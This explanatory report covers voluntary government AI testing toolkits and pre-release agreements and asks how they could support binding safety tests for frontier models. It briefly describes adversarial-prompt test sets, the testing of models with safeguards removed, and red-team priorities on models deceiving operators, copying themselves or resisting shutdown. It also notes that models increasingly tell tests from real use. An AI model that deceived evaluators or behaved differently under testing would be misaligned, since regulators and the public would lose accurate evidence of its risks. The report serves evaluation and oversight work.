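# Voluntary AI testing toolkits and the road to binding safety tests for frontier models

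## What are voluntary testing toolkits, and what would binding tests require?

Voluntary AI testing toolkits are free software and written procedures that governments publish or sponsor to help companies and researchers check how an AI system behaves. No law requires anyone to use them. Since 2022, governments have also set up supervised schemes that match companies with specialist testers, and have signed agreements with AI developers that let officials examine new models before their public release. Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States run the best-known of these programmes.

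The value of voluntary testing toolkits to lawmakers depends on how much they already provide of what a legislature would need to require safety tests for the most capable AI models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three US proposals, one of them still a discussion draft, that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to establish evaluations for advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. OpenAI, whose own models would face such tests, asked Congress in September 2026 for mandatory rules that include independent assessment and evaluation before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. If Congress passes any such rules, someone will have to write the tests, run them and decide what a bad result means.

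### Soft law, binding tests and the vocabulary of testing

Soft law consists of rules, standards or commitments that no court or regulator can enforce. Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, contrasts it with hard law, which is backed by courts and penalties and is difficult to change once in place. Governments can write soft law quickly and revise it easily, but a company that abandons it risks little more than public criticism.

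A signed document can still be soft law. The US government's 2024 testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic are signed memoranda of understanding, but they are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, developers may offer officials early access to their models. Liu calls the order "a textbook example of soft law". Its text, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence.

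Binding tests, by contrast, are those that a law or regulator requires, with a penalty or a blocked release for anyone who does not comply. Not all binding AI laws require testing. A statute that only requires a developer to publish its safety policy is enforceable, but the developer can comply without testing anything.

The tests discussed here are for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A model at the frontier in 2024 is unremarkable in late 2026, so a law that names particular models or sets a fixed level of capability will quickly become outdated.

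An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or application can do, or tends to do. These can differ, since a model may be able to write malicious code yet almost never do so in ordinary use. Two common methods are benchmarks and red teaming. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks, which makes it possible to compare systems. Other people can repeat a benchmark and expect a similar score. In red teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or behave harmfully, and change their approach when an attempt does not work. This can expose weaknesses that nobody thought to test for in a benchmark, but the results depend a good deal on who the testers are and how long they spend.

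### Three voluntary instruments

Whoever downloads a testing toolkit runs the tests themselves. Singapore's AI Verify, which dates from May 2022, is a set of technical tests and process checks for self-assessment. *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, 2022) explains that the toolkit checks developers' claims about their own systems. It does not define ethical standards or guarantee that a system is safe or free of bias. The UK's Inspect, software for building and running evaluations, is also open to anyone. The UK government's *AI Safety Institute releases new AI safety evaluations platform* presented it as a way for a wide range of groups to develop their own tests. Both governments provide the tools but may never learn what users measured with them.

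A testing sandbox is a supervised programme in which companies have their AI systems tested, sometimes with relief from rules that would otherwise apply. Singapore's version offers no such relief. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox*, an overview for applicants, the foundation and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) try to match a company that has built or deployed an AI application with a specialist firm, which runs the tests. The results stay confidential between the firm and the company, although participants must publish limited details of how the testing was done. Regulators may observe unless the company objects. The organisers hope to gather material for later technical standards and to help a market in AI testing grow.

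The word "sandbox" has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Software engineers use it for a closed-off computer system where a program can run without affecting anything outside. Bengio and colleagues use "sandboxing" in this sense, for example to describe restricting an AI system's internet access or file permissions. Singapore's scheme is not a sandbox in this sense, and the AI Verify Foundation lists a software environment among the things participants will not get. It is clearer to call the programme a testing sandbox and the closed-off system an isolated test environment. Officials can test a frontier model in an isolated test environment without a testing sandbox.

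Under pre-release testing agreements, the government itself tests models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US measurement agency, announced such agreements in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The US AI Safety Institute was to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release, and planned to suggest safety improvements. An AI safety institute is a government body set up to test advanced AI, even if it now has another name. The US institute has been called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) since June 2025.

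Outsiders know these arrangements mainly from announcements. NIST declined to share the 2024 memoranda because of "commercial sensitivities", as reported in Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* does disclose that developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. They do this because when a model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, for example, the tester learns very little about what information the model could provide without its safeguards.

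### Testing an application and testing a frontier model

Suppose a hospital puts a chatbot on its website. To check whether it invents facts, a tester might ask it questions that patients really ask, compare its answers with the hospital's own documents and count the errors. Someone then has to decide how many errors are too many. Singapore's sandbox is for this kind of testing. The AI Verify Foundation's basic list of risks consists of hallucination (false statements that a system presents as fact), undesirable content, disclosure of private data and vulnerability to hostile prompts. Participants in the sandbox choose tests that suit the use and explain what thresholds they used to tell good results from bad.

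Testers of frontier models ask what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted against its operators. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) sets out early priorities for this testing, including whether a model could help with cybercrime or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether determined users could break its safeguards. Testers would also look for abilities that might lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving operators, copying itself without help or adapting to attempts to stop it. The priorities also included effects on society, such as bias and manipulation, so the British programme overlapped somewhat with the concerns of application testers.

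These questions call for other methods. To find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon, researchers can run an uplift study, which compares how well people perform a task with the model and with, say, only the internet. The hospital's tester can check answers against documents on file, but the knowledge needed to mark a weapons test may be secret. The British officials argued that, for this reason, only governments can run national security evaluations. A clean result is also harder to interpret. Fifty correct answers to typical patients' questions are some evidence that the next answer will be correct too, but a tester who finds no dangerous ability in a frontier model may not have tried hard enough to bring it out.

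The hospital's chatbot may well run on a frontier model, in which case one kind of test applies to the chatbot and the other to the model underneath. A model that officials judged unlikely to help someone build a weapon can still make up a drug dosage. Faultless answers to patients are also almost no evidence of what the model would do without the hospital's restrictions. Singapore's sandbox only admits testing firms that can distinguish an application from its underlying model.

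AI Verify and Singapore's sandbox are therefore for testing applications. Pre-release agreements cover frontier models, and Inspect is the one toolkit built with frontier testing in mind. This distinction matters for the opening question because wide use of application tests doesn't show that a country can test frontier models. A country could have hundreds of companies checking their chatbots with official software and still have nobody able to judge whether a new model would help a novice make a pathogen.

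### Chronology, 2022 to 2026

- 26 May 2022: Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information announces AI Verify.
- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI give the White House voluntary commitments that include internal and external security testing before release, according to ANSI's *Leading AI Companies Sign U.S. Government Commitment on Safety, Security, and Trust* (2023).
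- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies make voluntary commitments, which officials call a "bridge to government action" in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).
- 2 November 2023: Britain opens the first AI safety institute, with the announcement in the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. At that month's international summit, the UK government announces, governments and AI companies agree to work together on testing models before and after release.
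- February 2024: The US AI Safety Institute starts work, by Nextgov/FCW's account.
- 10 May 2024: The UK government releases Inspect to the public.
- 29 August 2024: NIST announces the testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- 7 July 2025: The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA open the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, after a pilot that began in February.
- 5 May 2026: NIST announces CAISI agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated terms, as reported in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
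- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which the White House publishes.

### The seven parts of testing capacity

A regulator that has to test frontier models, and act on what it finds, needs seven things. Together they make up its testing capacity.

1. Legal authority. A regulator that cannot demand a test depends on the goodwill of developers, and a developer with a worrying model has the most reason to withhold it. The British institute began without this power; its founders wrote that it "is not a regulator".

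2. A rule for which models the law covers. Developers must be able to tell whether the duty applies to them, and a regulator with limited staff cannot examine every model. Under the June 2026 order, the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber abilities.

3. Valid tests. Validity is the degree to which a test result supports the conclusion drawn from it, and a regulator that blocks or permits a release on the strength of a score needs that score to mean something. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models more often distinguish a test from real use.

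4. Access to models. Testers can examine only what a developer hands over, so the regulator needs each model early enough to act on the result, and in a form whose safeguards do not hide what it can do.

5. Skilled staff with secure computing. Tests for weapons knowledge or hacking ability need specialists to design and interpret them, and machines from which neither an unreleased model nor the secret test material can leak.

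6. Competent outside testers. Government teams may be too small to handle every release, and a regulator that relies on private firms needs some form of accreditation, meaning formal recognition that a firm is competent. The need varies with the design of the law. Of the three US proposals, Hashim and colleagues report, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

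7. A rule linking results to decisions. Without one, a developer can read an alarming result and release the model anyway. The founders of the British institute left this part out on purpose: they said it would not label any system "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

A legislature can create legal authority, a rule on coverage and a rule for decisions by statute. It can also order companies to grant access, though officials and developers still have to work out how to move an unreleased model safely. Valid tests and experienced testers take longer, and a legislature can't create them by passing a law. Hashim and colleagues criticise the SAFE AI Act because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, a very long wait at the present pace of AI. But 18 months would be a short time for a regulator that had to hire its first testers after the law passed.

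## How do the testing toolkits work?

AI Verify, the oldest of the toolkits, combines a long checklist with a few statistical tests. A company answers the checklist by citing documents about how it manages an AI system, and the tests run on the model itself. Singapore designed both before chatbots became common, for models that sort or score things, such as one that predicts whether a loan applicant will default.

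### AI Verify's checklist

The checklist follows 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and a last one covering inclusive growth and the well-being of society and the environment. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists between one check (explainability) and 17 (safety) under each principle, for a total of 106.

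Each check consists of an outcome, a process that should lead to it, and evidence that the company followed the process. The checklist, *AI Verify Testing Framework for Traditional and Generative AI*, begins with transparency. One outcome is that users receive the information they need about the AI system in an accessible form. One process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. The company then ticks "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and can add an explanation. Here "Yes" means that the policy exists, so a company could truthfully tick it even if its staff ignored the policy.

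Some checks require actual testing. To check repeatability, a company gives the model the same input several times and sees whether the outputs stay within limits that the system's owner chooses. The owner could choose generous limits.

In May 2025 the foundation extended the checklist to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. The checklist now marks each check as applying to traditional AI, generative AI or both. One new check for generative AI is whether users can tell that they are dealing with a machine, for example from a label or disclaimer.

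### AI Verify's technical tests

The software tests only three of the 11 principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. The AI Verify Foundation's specimen report, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), shows how these tests work on a mock credit-risk model at an invented firm, ABC Company.

The fairness test compares a model's errors across groups. AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features* lists eight measures to choose from, one of which is the false discovery rate. For a model that predicts defaults, this is the share of predicted defaulters who would in fact have repaid:

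false discovery rate = false positives ÷ (false positives + true positives)

The software calculates the rate for each group and reports the difference, which should ideally be close to zero. In the mock report, the differences between two gender groups are 0.04 for one predicted class and 0.01 for the other. A company could choose a measure that makes its model look fair, because when two groups actually default at different rates, an imperfect model generally can't give equal results for both on all eight measures.

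The main method for explainability is SHAP, which borrows an idea from game theory. It treats the model's inputs (income, loan amount and so on) as players in a team and divides the credit for each prediction among them. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. The mock model's eight inputs include age, gender and race. The recommendation beside the chart covers only how much of this information to share with stakeholders and contains no warning about using race to judge loan applicants.

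The robustness test makes small changes to the test records, chosen to alter the model's predictions, then measures accuracy again. The mock model's accuracy falls from 50% to 26%. The report says that the model may not be robust and suggests remedies such as adding noise to the training data. For image classifiers, the software can blur the images instead.

All of these are black-box tests, which examine a model's inputs and outputs but not its inner workings. A company can upload a model built with one of several common programming libraries, or let the toolkit query it over a connection. According to AI Verify Foundation documentation, the connection works with any kind of model but only with data in tables. The foundation's *FAQs* limit uploaded models to 4 gigabytes and recommend about 100 records of test data. With 100 records split between two groups, a fairness gap of 0.04 could easily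 be due to chance.

The three tests need a model that returns a category or a number, which the software can compare with a correct answer. A frontier model returns essays, computer code and actions. It is also far larger than 4 gigabytes, though this is a lesser obstacle. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* (2023) states that the software cannot test generative AI. The checklist has since expanded to cover generative AI, but the three tests have not.

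### Who reads the report, and can a model fail?

The specimen report is 71 pages long. ABC Company answered "Yes" to 32 of the 85 checks then in use, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. For each principle, the report lists what the company has not done, explains the possible consequences and makes a recommendation, but it gives no overall grade.

The summary page states that the company successfully ran three out of three technical tests, which means only that the software finished running them. A hurried reader could easily think the model had passed all three, but its accuracy fell by about half in one of them, the robustness test.

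AI Verify has no pass mark ("no pass or fail", in the words of the 2023 leaflet). The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify* explains that the framework has a place for thresholds (recognised values for a given measure), but that this was left empty in the pilot version because AI and the methods for testing it were changing so quickly. Singapore's IMDA intended to collect thresholds for particular uses as more companies took part. Its January 2026 guidance still leaves each organisation to set its own thresholds.

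Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information described AI Verify reports as meant for developers, management and business partners. Companies run the software on their own systems, so their data and models stay in-house, and they decide who sees the results. They can also hire an outside auditor to use the toolkit. The AI Verify Foundation recognises a report as an AI Verify report only if the toolkit generated it and nobody has altered it. But according to the foundation's *How It Works*, the company first designs the report page by page, and this design determines which tests and checks it needs to complete. The foundation supplies standard templates, but a company that customises its report can leave tests out, so readers should ask which ones are missing.

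### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

Singapore built separate software for language models. Project Moonshot, which the foundation launched in May 2024, runs benchmarks and red teaming on large language models (LLMs) and on applications that use them. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* give an example of a test item: a true-or-false question on whether nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. (It is a Malay dish, and the chicken is not what defines it.)

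IMDA also released a manual, the Starter Kit, for public consultation in 2025. The consultation version covered the same four risks as the foundation's basic list for its testing sandbox. Version 1.0, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), added a fifth risk, bias in decision making, and renamed data disclosure "data leakage".

Setting up a test takes a few minutes. In the AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*, the user connects Moonshot to an application and chooses a "cookbook", a set of tests for one risk. To test for data disclosure, the user must also connect a second language model to grade the answers. The user decides how many prompts to send and starts the run. Moonshot produces a grade from A to E and a file with every prompt, answer and evaluation. The foundation advises users to decide for themselves what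 grade is acceptable. IMDA also offers a version that repeats the tests automatically whenever a company updates its application.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* list the tests for the original four risks:

- Hallucination: 17,487 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used benchmark of general knowledge, and 276 questions about Singapore.
- Undesirable content: among others, sets of 100 prompts on subjects such as violent crime, hate and suicide, and sets of 25 on subjects such as medical and financial advice. A model trained to recognise unsafe text, Llama Guard 2, grades these answers.
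- Data disclosure: 100 prompts about private information, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge.
- Adversarial prompts: 251 attempts to override the application's instructions, again with GPT-4o as the judge.

One of the sets on undesirable content covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An application earns a high grade if its answers do not enable or encourage anyone to make such a weapon. An application that refuses all 100 prompts will therefore do very well, even if the underlying model could explain exactly how to produce nerve gas. The test is sensible for a company that wants its chatbot to behave, but not for a regulator checking frontier models for severe risks.

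A set of 100 prompts is also small for catching rare failures. If an application gives a harmful answer to 1% of such prompts, the chance of seeing no failures in 100 prompts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. IMDA warns users about this problem but seems to underestimate it. IMDA states in the kit that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts. By the same calculation, 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing a failure, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

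Much of the Starter Kit is advice on designing tests, since ready-made ones often don't fit. IMDA recommends no public benchmark for bias or data leakage, because both depend on what an application does and what data it can access. To test for bias, a tester can compare outcomes across groups, or change one attribute of an imaginary applicant and see whether the decision changes.

The kit's method for checking long answers is a good example of its level of detail. The tester breaks an answer into separate claims and calculates two figures:

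precision = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer

completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the expected answer

If a hospital's chatbot makes five claims about preparing for an operation and four are accurate, its precision is 80%. If the hospital's leaflet makes eight claims and the chatbot's answer includes four of them, its completeness is 50%. IMDA suggests that some question-answering applications may put precision first, since users can ask another question. A hospital might put completeness first if the missing claims included the instruction not to eat before the operation.

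IMDA recommends testing the application as a whole and then its parts, such as the input and output filters and the component that looks up documents. A correct answer can hide a fault, for instance if the application retrieved an irrelevant document but the model still answered correctly.

The Starter Kit gives much more guidance on pass marks than AI Verify does, but it doesn't impose any. IMDA argues that companies should set their thresholds before testing so that they can't change them after seeing the results. For illegal content and high-stakes subjects such as self-harm, the kit recommends a threshold of zero failures on the benchmark. In other cases, a company might compare its application with a human worker, a competitor or the previous version. Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, uses a default of 95% safe responses, which agencies can adjust.

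### Inspect, step by step

Testers can use Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's toolkit, to build almost any evaluation, whereas Singapore's toolkits are designed around the risks their developers consider important. According to the institute's *Inspect* documentation, it includes over 200 ready-made evaluations and works with models from more than 20 providers.

Every evaluation in Inspect has a dataset of test items, a solver that gets an answer from the model, and a scorer that marks the answer. For a quiz, the solver can send each question to the model and collect the reply. In tests of hacking ability, the model has to take actions, so the tester also supplies tools and an isolated environment.

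One of the institute's examples is a "capture the flag" challenge, a common exercise in computer security. The player has to find a piece of text, the flag, hidden somewhere in a computer system. To illustrate each stage, suppose the challenge is a file of scrambled text that decodes to the flag "picoCTF{paper_lantern}".

The item begins as a dataset entry that contains the file, a prompt explaining the challenge, and the correct flag, which Inspect calls the target. By this point, the tester has already made an important choice about where to get the challenge. A challenge from a public competition is free, but the model's training data may include the solution, in which case the test measures memory. Writing a new challenge and keeping it secret avoids this problem but takes more work.

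Inspect then starts the isolated test environment, in this case a container, which has its own files and programs, and copies the scrambled file into it. The tester decides what software is available there and whether the model can reach the internet. With internet access, the model could look up decoding methods, as a real attacker would, but it could also find a published solution or affect systems outside the test.

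The next component is the solver, which in the institute's example is an agent, a program that lets a model work through a task in repeated steps. The agent prompts the model to play capture the flag and gives it two tools, one for running system commands and one for running Python code. The model might first send a command to list the files, which the agent runs in the container before returning the result. The model might then open the file, recognise the type of scrambling, write a few lines of Python to reverse it and submit the decoded text.

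The tester controls how much help and how many chances the model gets. The example allows three attempts and caps the conversation at 30 messages. If a model had a 30% chance of solving the challenge on each independent attempt, three attempts would raise its chance of success to about 66%. Better tools or a better prompt can raise it further. An earlier version of the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* documentation shows how to link several solvers so that the model reasons step by step, answers and then criticises its own answer. Testers use the term *elicitation* for this effort to bring out a model's full ability. Tests for severe risks need a lot of it, because criminals with a stolen or unguarded model would try more than once.

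The scorer in this example checks whether the target appears in the submitted answer, and it does, so the model passes. This check takes little compute and gives an unambiguous result, but it gives no credit for partial success. A model that decoded all but the last few characters would fail, just like one that never opened the file. For questions without a single correct wording, the tester can use a model as the judge instead. By default, Inspect's model-graded scorers use the model under test to grade its own answers, so a careful tester will choose a different model as the judge.

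Finally, Inspect writes a log, which includes a transcript of what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results. The log can be more informative than the score, because a reader can find out whether a model that failed lacked the skill, refused to take part, reached the message limit or had a broken tool. Only a lack of skill is evidence that the model can't do the task. Testers can also search the transcripts of many items at once for refusals and other problems.

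Two competent testers could give the same model the same challenge and get opposite results because one allowed more attempts. A score from Inspect is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the test settings. The software also doesn't define how many solved challenges should cause concern.

### Tools from the United States and Japan

NIST's Dioptra is software for studying attacks on AI models. Researchers use it to run the same model under different attacks and defences and compare the results. For example, they can measure how much accuracy an image classifier loses when someone tampers with its training data. Dioptra has a similar purpose to AI Verify's robustness test, but it covers more kinds of attack and is more of a research tool. It was not designed to test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

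In January 2026, CAISI, which is part of NIST, also published draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations of language models. The guidance is a document, not software, and covers good practice in choosing a benchmark that suits the question, running it and reporting the results. It is useful alongside Inspect, where results depend heavily on settings that testers may not think to report.

Japan's AI Safety Institute offers an open-source evaluation tool for AI systems that use language models. It follows the institute's guide to AI safety evaluation, which covers subjects including harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy and security. The risks it covers are much closer to those in Singapore's Starter Kit than to those in the British institute's work on frontier models.

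### What a regulator could reuse

| Toolkit | Owner | Object tested | Risks covered | Output | Who runs it | Can it test a frontier model for severe risks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify | AI Verify Foundation, Singapore | Company procedures; models that classify or predict from tables or images | Poor governance, unfairness, unexplained decisions, fragility | Report without a pass mark | The company or its auditor | No |
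| Project Moonshot with the Starter Kit | AI Verify Foundation and IMDA, Singapore | Language models and applications that use them | Hallucination, bias, undesirable content, data leakage, adversarial prompts | Grades from A to E, report, detailed results file | The company or a testing firm | No; its weapons prompts test whether the system avoids helping, not what it could do |
| Inspect | UK AI Security Institute | Language models and agents | Any the tester builds a test for | Scores and full logs | Anyone, including governments | Yes, with suitable test items, access and expertise |
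| Dioptra | NIST, United States | Machine-learning models | Attacks on the model | Comparison of results under attack | Researchers and developers | Not designed for this |
| Benchmark guidance | CAISI, United States | Language models | Any that a benchmark measures | None of its own; it is advice | Anyone who evaluates models | Only as advice on the benchmark part |
| Japan's evaluation tool | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Systems that use language models | Harmful output, misinformation, fairness, privacy, security and others | Evaluation results | Developers and providers | Not designed for this |

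A regulator could take over the software almost at once. AI Verify's toolkit and Moonshot both have permissive open-source licences, and the UK AI Security Institute says other government institutions have already adopted Inspect for their own evaluations. AI Verify's format of outcome, process and evidence would suit an inspector checking whether a developer followed its own safety procedures. An evaluation written for Inspect can run on a new model with little change, which would save a small agency a lot of work.

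Logs may be the most valuable part of the toolkits. If a law required developers to hand over complete logs, officials could check how hard a developer had tried to bring out a dangerous ability. Officials would need to specify the tools, the number of attempts and the limits in advance. They would also need the logs of every run, because a developer could otherwise repeat a test ten times and submit only the most reassuring result.

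The thresholds for binding tests would have to come from outside these toolkits. Singapore lets each company set its own, and Inspect has none. Even IMDA's strictest recommendation, zero failures on a benchmark of illegal content, concerns an application's answers. It doesn't address how much help with a biological weapon is too much, or how many hacking challenges a model may solve before the government should delay its release.

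A regulator would also need to commission its own test items rather than rely on the published ones. Developers can train their models on published items, deliberately or by accident, and the most revealing questions about weapons have to stay secret.

The software also has no binding force, so a company can run a test and delete a result it dislikes without breaking any of the toolkit's rules.

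## Why might voluntary testing lead to binding rules, or delay them?

A voluntary test poses little risk to a company that can delete a bad result. Supporters of voluntary schemes can accept this and still favor them, because testing now could make a later law easier to write and enforce. Critics reply that testing also makes such a law look less necessary. Both could be right if officials learn a great deal from a scheme while legislators lose interest in passing a law.

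### How voluntary testing could prepare a law

Officials who test models under a voluntary agreement learn how long an evaluation takes, what developers object to and what they failed to request. That experience should help them write better legal clauses on access to models. In an article published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, Liu lists regulators' technical capacity as one of soft law's benefits. But officials learn from the tests only if they take part or see the results, and those who only publish a toolkit may do neither.

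Testing methods can also improve with use. Testers who run the same procedure on many systems learn which steps give inconsistent results and can agree on a better version. A legislature can then refer to that version in a statute and leave the details to a standards body, which can revise them without new legislation.

A law that relies on outside testing firms also needs those firms to exist when it takes effect. Few investors would fund a firm whose business depends on a law that may never pass, but voluntary testing can give a firm paying customers now, so that it can hire and train people. Singapore's testing sandbox could help this market grow, though only for firms that test applications.

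Companies that test voluntarily may come to want binding rules. If a developer delays each release by a month for testing and loses customers to a rival that releases at once, it has a reason to ask for a rule that makes the rival wait too. OpenAI's request to Congress for mandatory rules fits this pattern, though a company might also make such a request because it wants one federal law instead of several state ones.

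Scholars of international law have studied how rules between states move from voluntary to binding. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Abbott and Snidal (2000) describe hard law as legally binding and precise, with a third party authorized to interpret and apply it. Law becomes softer as any of these three properties weakens. A statute that required "adequate" testing of frontier models would be binding but imprecise. If it named the tests but let each developer judge its own results, it would be binding and precise but would give no third party authority. Under pre-release agreements, a government body does the testing, but the developer has no enforceable duty to supply the model.

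Abbott and Snidal later set out three pathways to closer cooperation, summarised in Shaffer and Pollack's *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010). States can sign a general framework and add detail later, start with a few members and admit more, or adopt a non-binding instrument and eventually make it binding. Voluntary testing could follow all three if the tests became more specific, more developers took part and testing finally became a legal duty. But Abbott and Snidal do not expect this every time. They argue that states often prefer soft law for its own sake, because it is easier to negotiate and easier to adapt when the facts are uncertain.

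Soft law may be the most that states can get from a neighbour that refuses to sign a treaty. The comparison with companies is limited, because a government can pass a law that applies to them without their consent. Uncertainty about which tests work is therefore a better reason for a government to begin with a voluntary scheme than the difficulty of reaching agreement.

### How it could delay one

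Legislators have little time and tend to act under public pressure. If officials and executives announce a testing agreement soon after an alarming incident, that pressure may fade before anyone drafts a bill. Developers who dislike regulation therefore have a reason to offer just enough testing to make a law seem unnecessary.

Shaffer and Pollack argue that hard and soft law can work against each other, because actors who dislike a binding rule sometimes promote a non-binding one to weaken it. They say most earlier scholars overlooked this conflict and treated the two as alternatives or complements. They expect hard and soft law to reinforce each other when powerful states agree on a common approach, and to conflict more when states disagree about who should bear the costs. In AI testing, a developer could use soft law against binding rules by citing its voluntary tests as a reason to weaken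 a state's safety law.

Voluntary schemes may also give a misleading picture of an industry. If only careful developers volunteer, their results will look reassuring, and a legislator could easily conclude that the whole industry is safe, even though the developers who stayed away might be the ones a law should cover.

Another worry is that weak tests become permanent. Once companies have built their procedures around a test and consultants have learned to administer it, a legislature looking for an existing standard may write it into law even if the test is weak.

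A voluntary scheme can also disappear quickly. Companies can leave, and a new government can cancel its predecessor's policies. Liu notes that the Trump administration rescinded earlier executive orders on AI oversight, and that a president can do this "with a signature". Staff and methods may survive a cancellation, but only if someone keeps funding them.

### Two American frameworks, one adopted and one abandoned

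The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is Liu's main example of soft law that became binding. A 2013 executive order directed NIST to write the framework, which it published in 2014 as voluntary guidance for managing cyber risk. Congress confirmed NIST's role that year but kept the framework voluntary.

The cybersecurity framework became compulsory for federal agencies in stages, without a new statute. FISMA, a federal information security law, already made each agency's chief information officer responsible for its security programme and required its inspector general to audit the programme every year. In 2016 officials reorganised the audit measures around the framework's five functions, so agencies had to answer in the framework's terms before anyone ordered them to adopt it. A 2017 executive order and a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' budget requests,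 then gave agencies 90 days to report on how they were managing cyber risks and applying the framework. An agency with a poor report risked having OMB flag or cut its request for IT money.

The requirement spread a little further through government contracts. Several states, including Ohio and Utah, also gave organisations a defence against data breach lawsuits if their security programmes followed a recognised standard such as the framework. But 12 years after publication, the framework is still voluntary for private operators of critical infrastructure as a whole.

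The Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights was a voluntary code that never became law. The Obama administration published it in 2012, setting out seven consumer rights over personal data, and President Obama promised to work with Congress to enact it. In 2015 the administration drafted a bill that the Federal Trade Commission would have enforced, but no member of Congress sponsored it. Companies said the bill would obstruct innovation, while consumer and civil liberties groups said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws.

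Liu argues that the executive branch could enforce cybersecurity standards by auditing agencies and threatening their budgets, but needed Congress for privacy because it had no such power over Facebook or Google. This is plausible, but the comparison is a little unfair to the privacy bill. The Obama administration wanted to bind companies across the economy, and nobody has managed to do that with the Cybersecurity Framework either. The framework succeeded at the easier task of binding the government itself.

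That difference matters for frontier AI because an agency that follows the framework is protecting its own networks, whereas frontier tests have to constrain a supplier to protect other people. As Liu notes, the federal government is a major buyer of AI and could make testing a condition of its contracts. But a developer could decline the contract, or sell the government an older model that had passed the tests while releasing a newer one to everybody else. The framework is also closer to AI Verify's checklist than to a test for dangerous abilities. Liu's evidence shows that agencies adopted it, but not whether they suffered fewer breaches.

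Frontier AI would be easier to regulate than consumer privacy in one respect, because a law would need to reach only a handful of companies. But the dispute over state laws is much the same, and Liu finds the resemblance "hard to miss". President Obama's promise was also a weak commitment, because it had no deadline and companies lost nothing when Congress did not act.

### Responsible Care: a voluntary code under measurement

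Responsible Care, a chemical industry scheme, offers the best evidence on what companies do after they join a voluntary scheme. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, created it in 1989. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and the public blamed chemical companies in general. The association required all its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices.

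The codes described practices companies should follow but set no targets for results. One required continuing reductions in waste and pollution without specifying an amount, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year, and their chief executives signed the assessments. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the first large study.

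For that study, King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The data came from annual reports on toxic emissions that larger plants must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency. Because a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, King and Lenox weighted each by its toxicity:

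toxicity weight = 1 ÷ the number of pounds at which a company must report an accidental spill

That threshold is one pound for highly toxic substances such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then compared each plant with others of its kind:

relative emissions = actual weighted emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and sector

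A positive figure meant the plant was dirtier than expected. King and Lenox put these figures on a common scale, averaged them across each firm's plants, and tracked how the averages changed from year to year.

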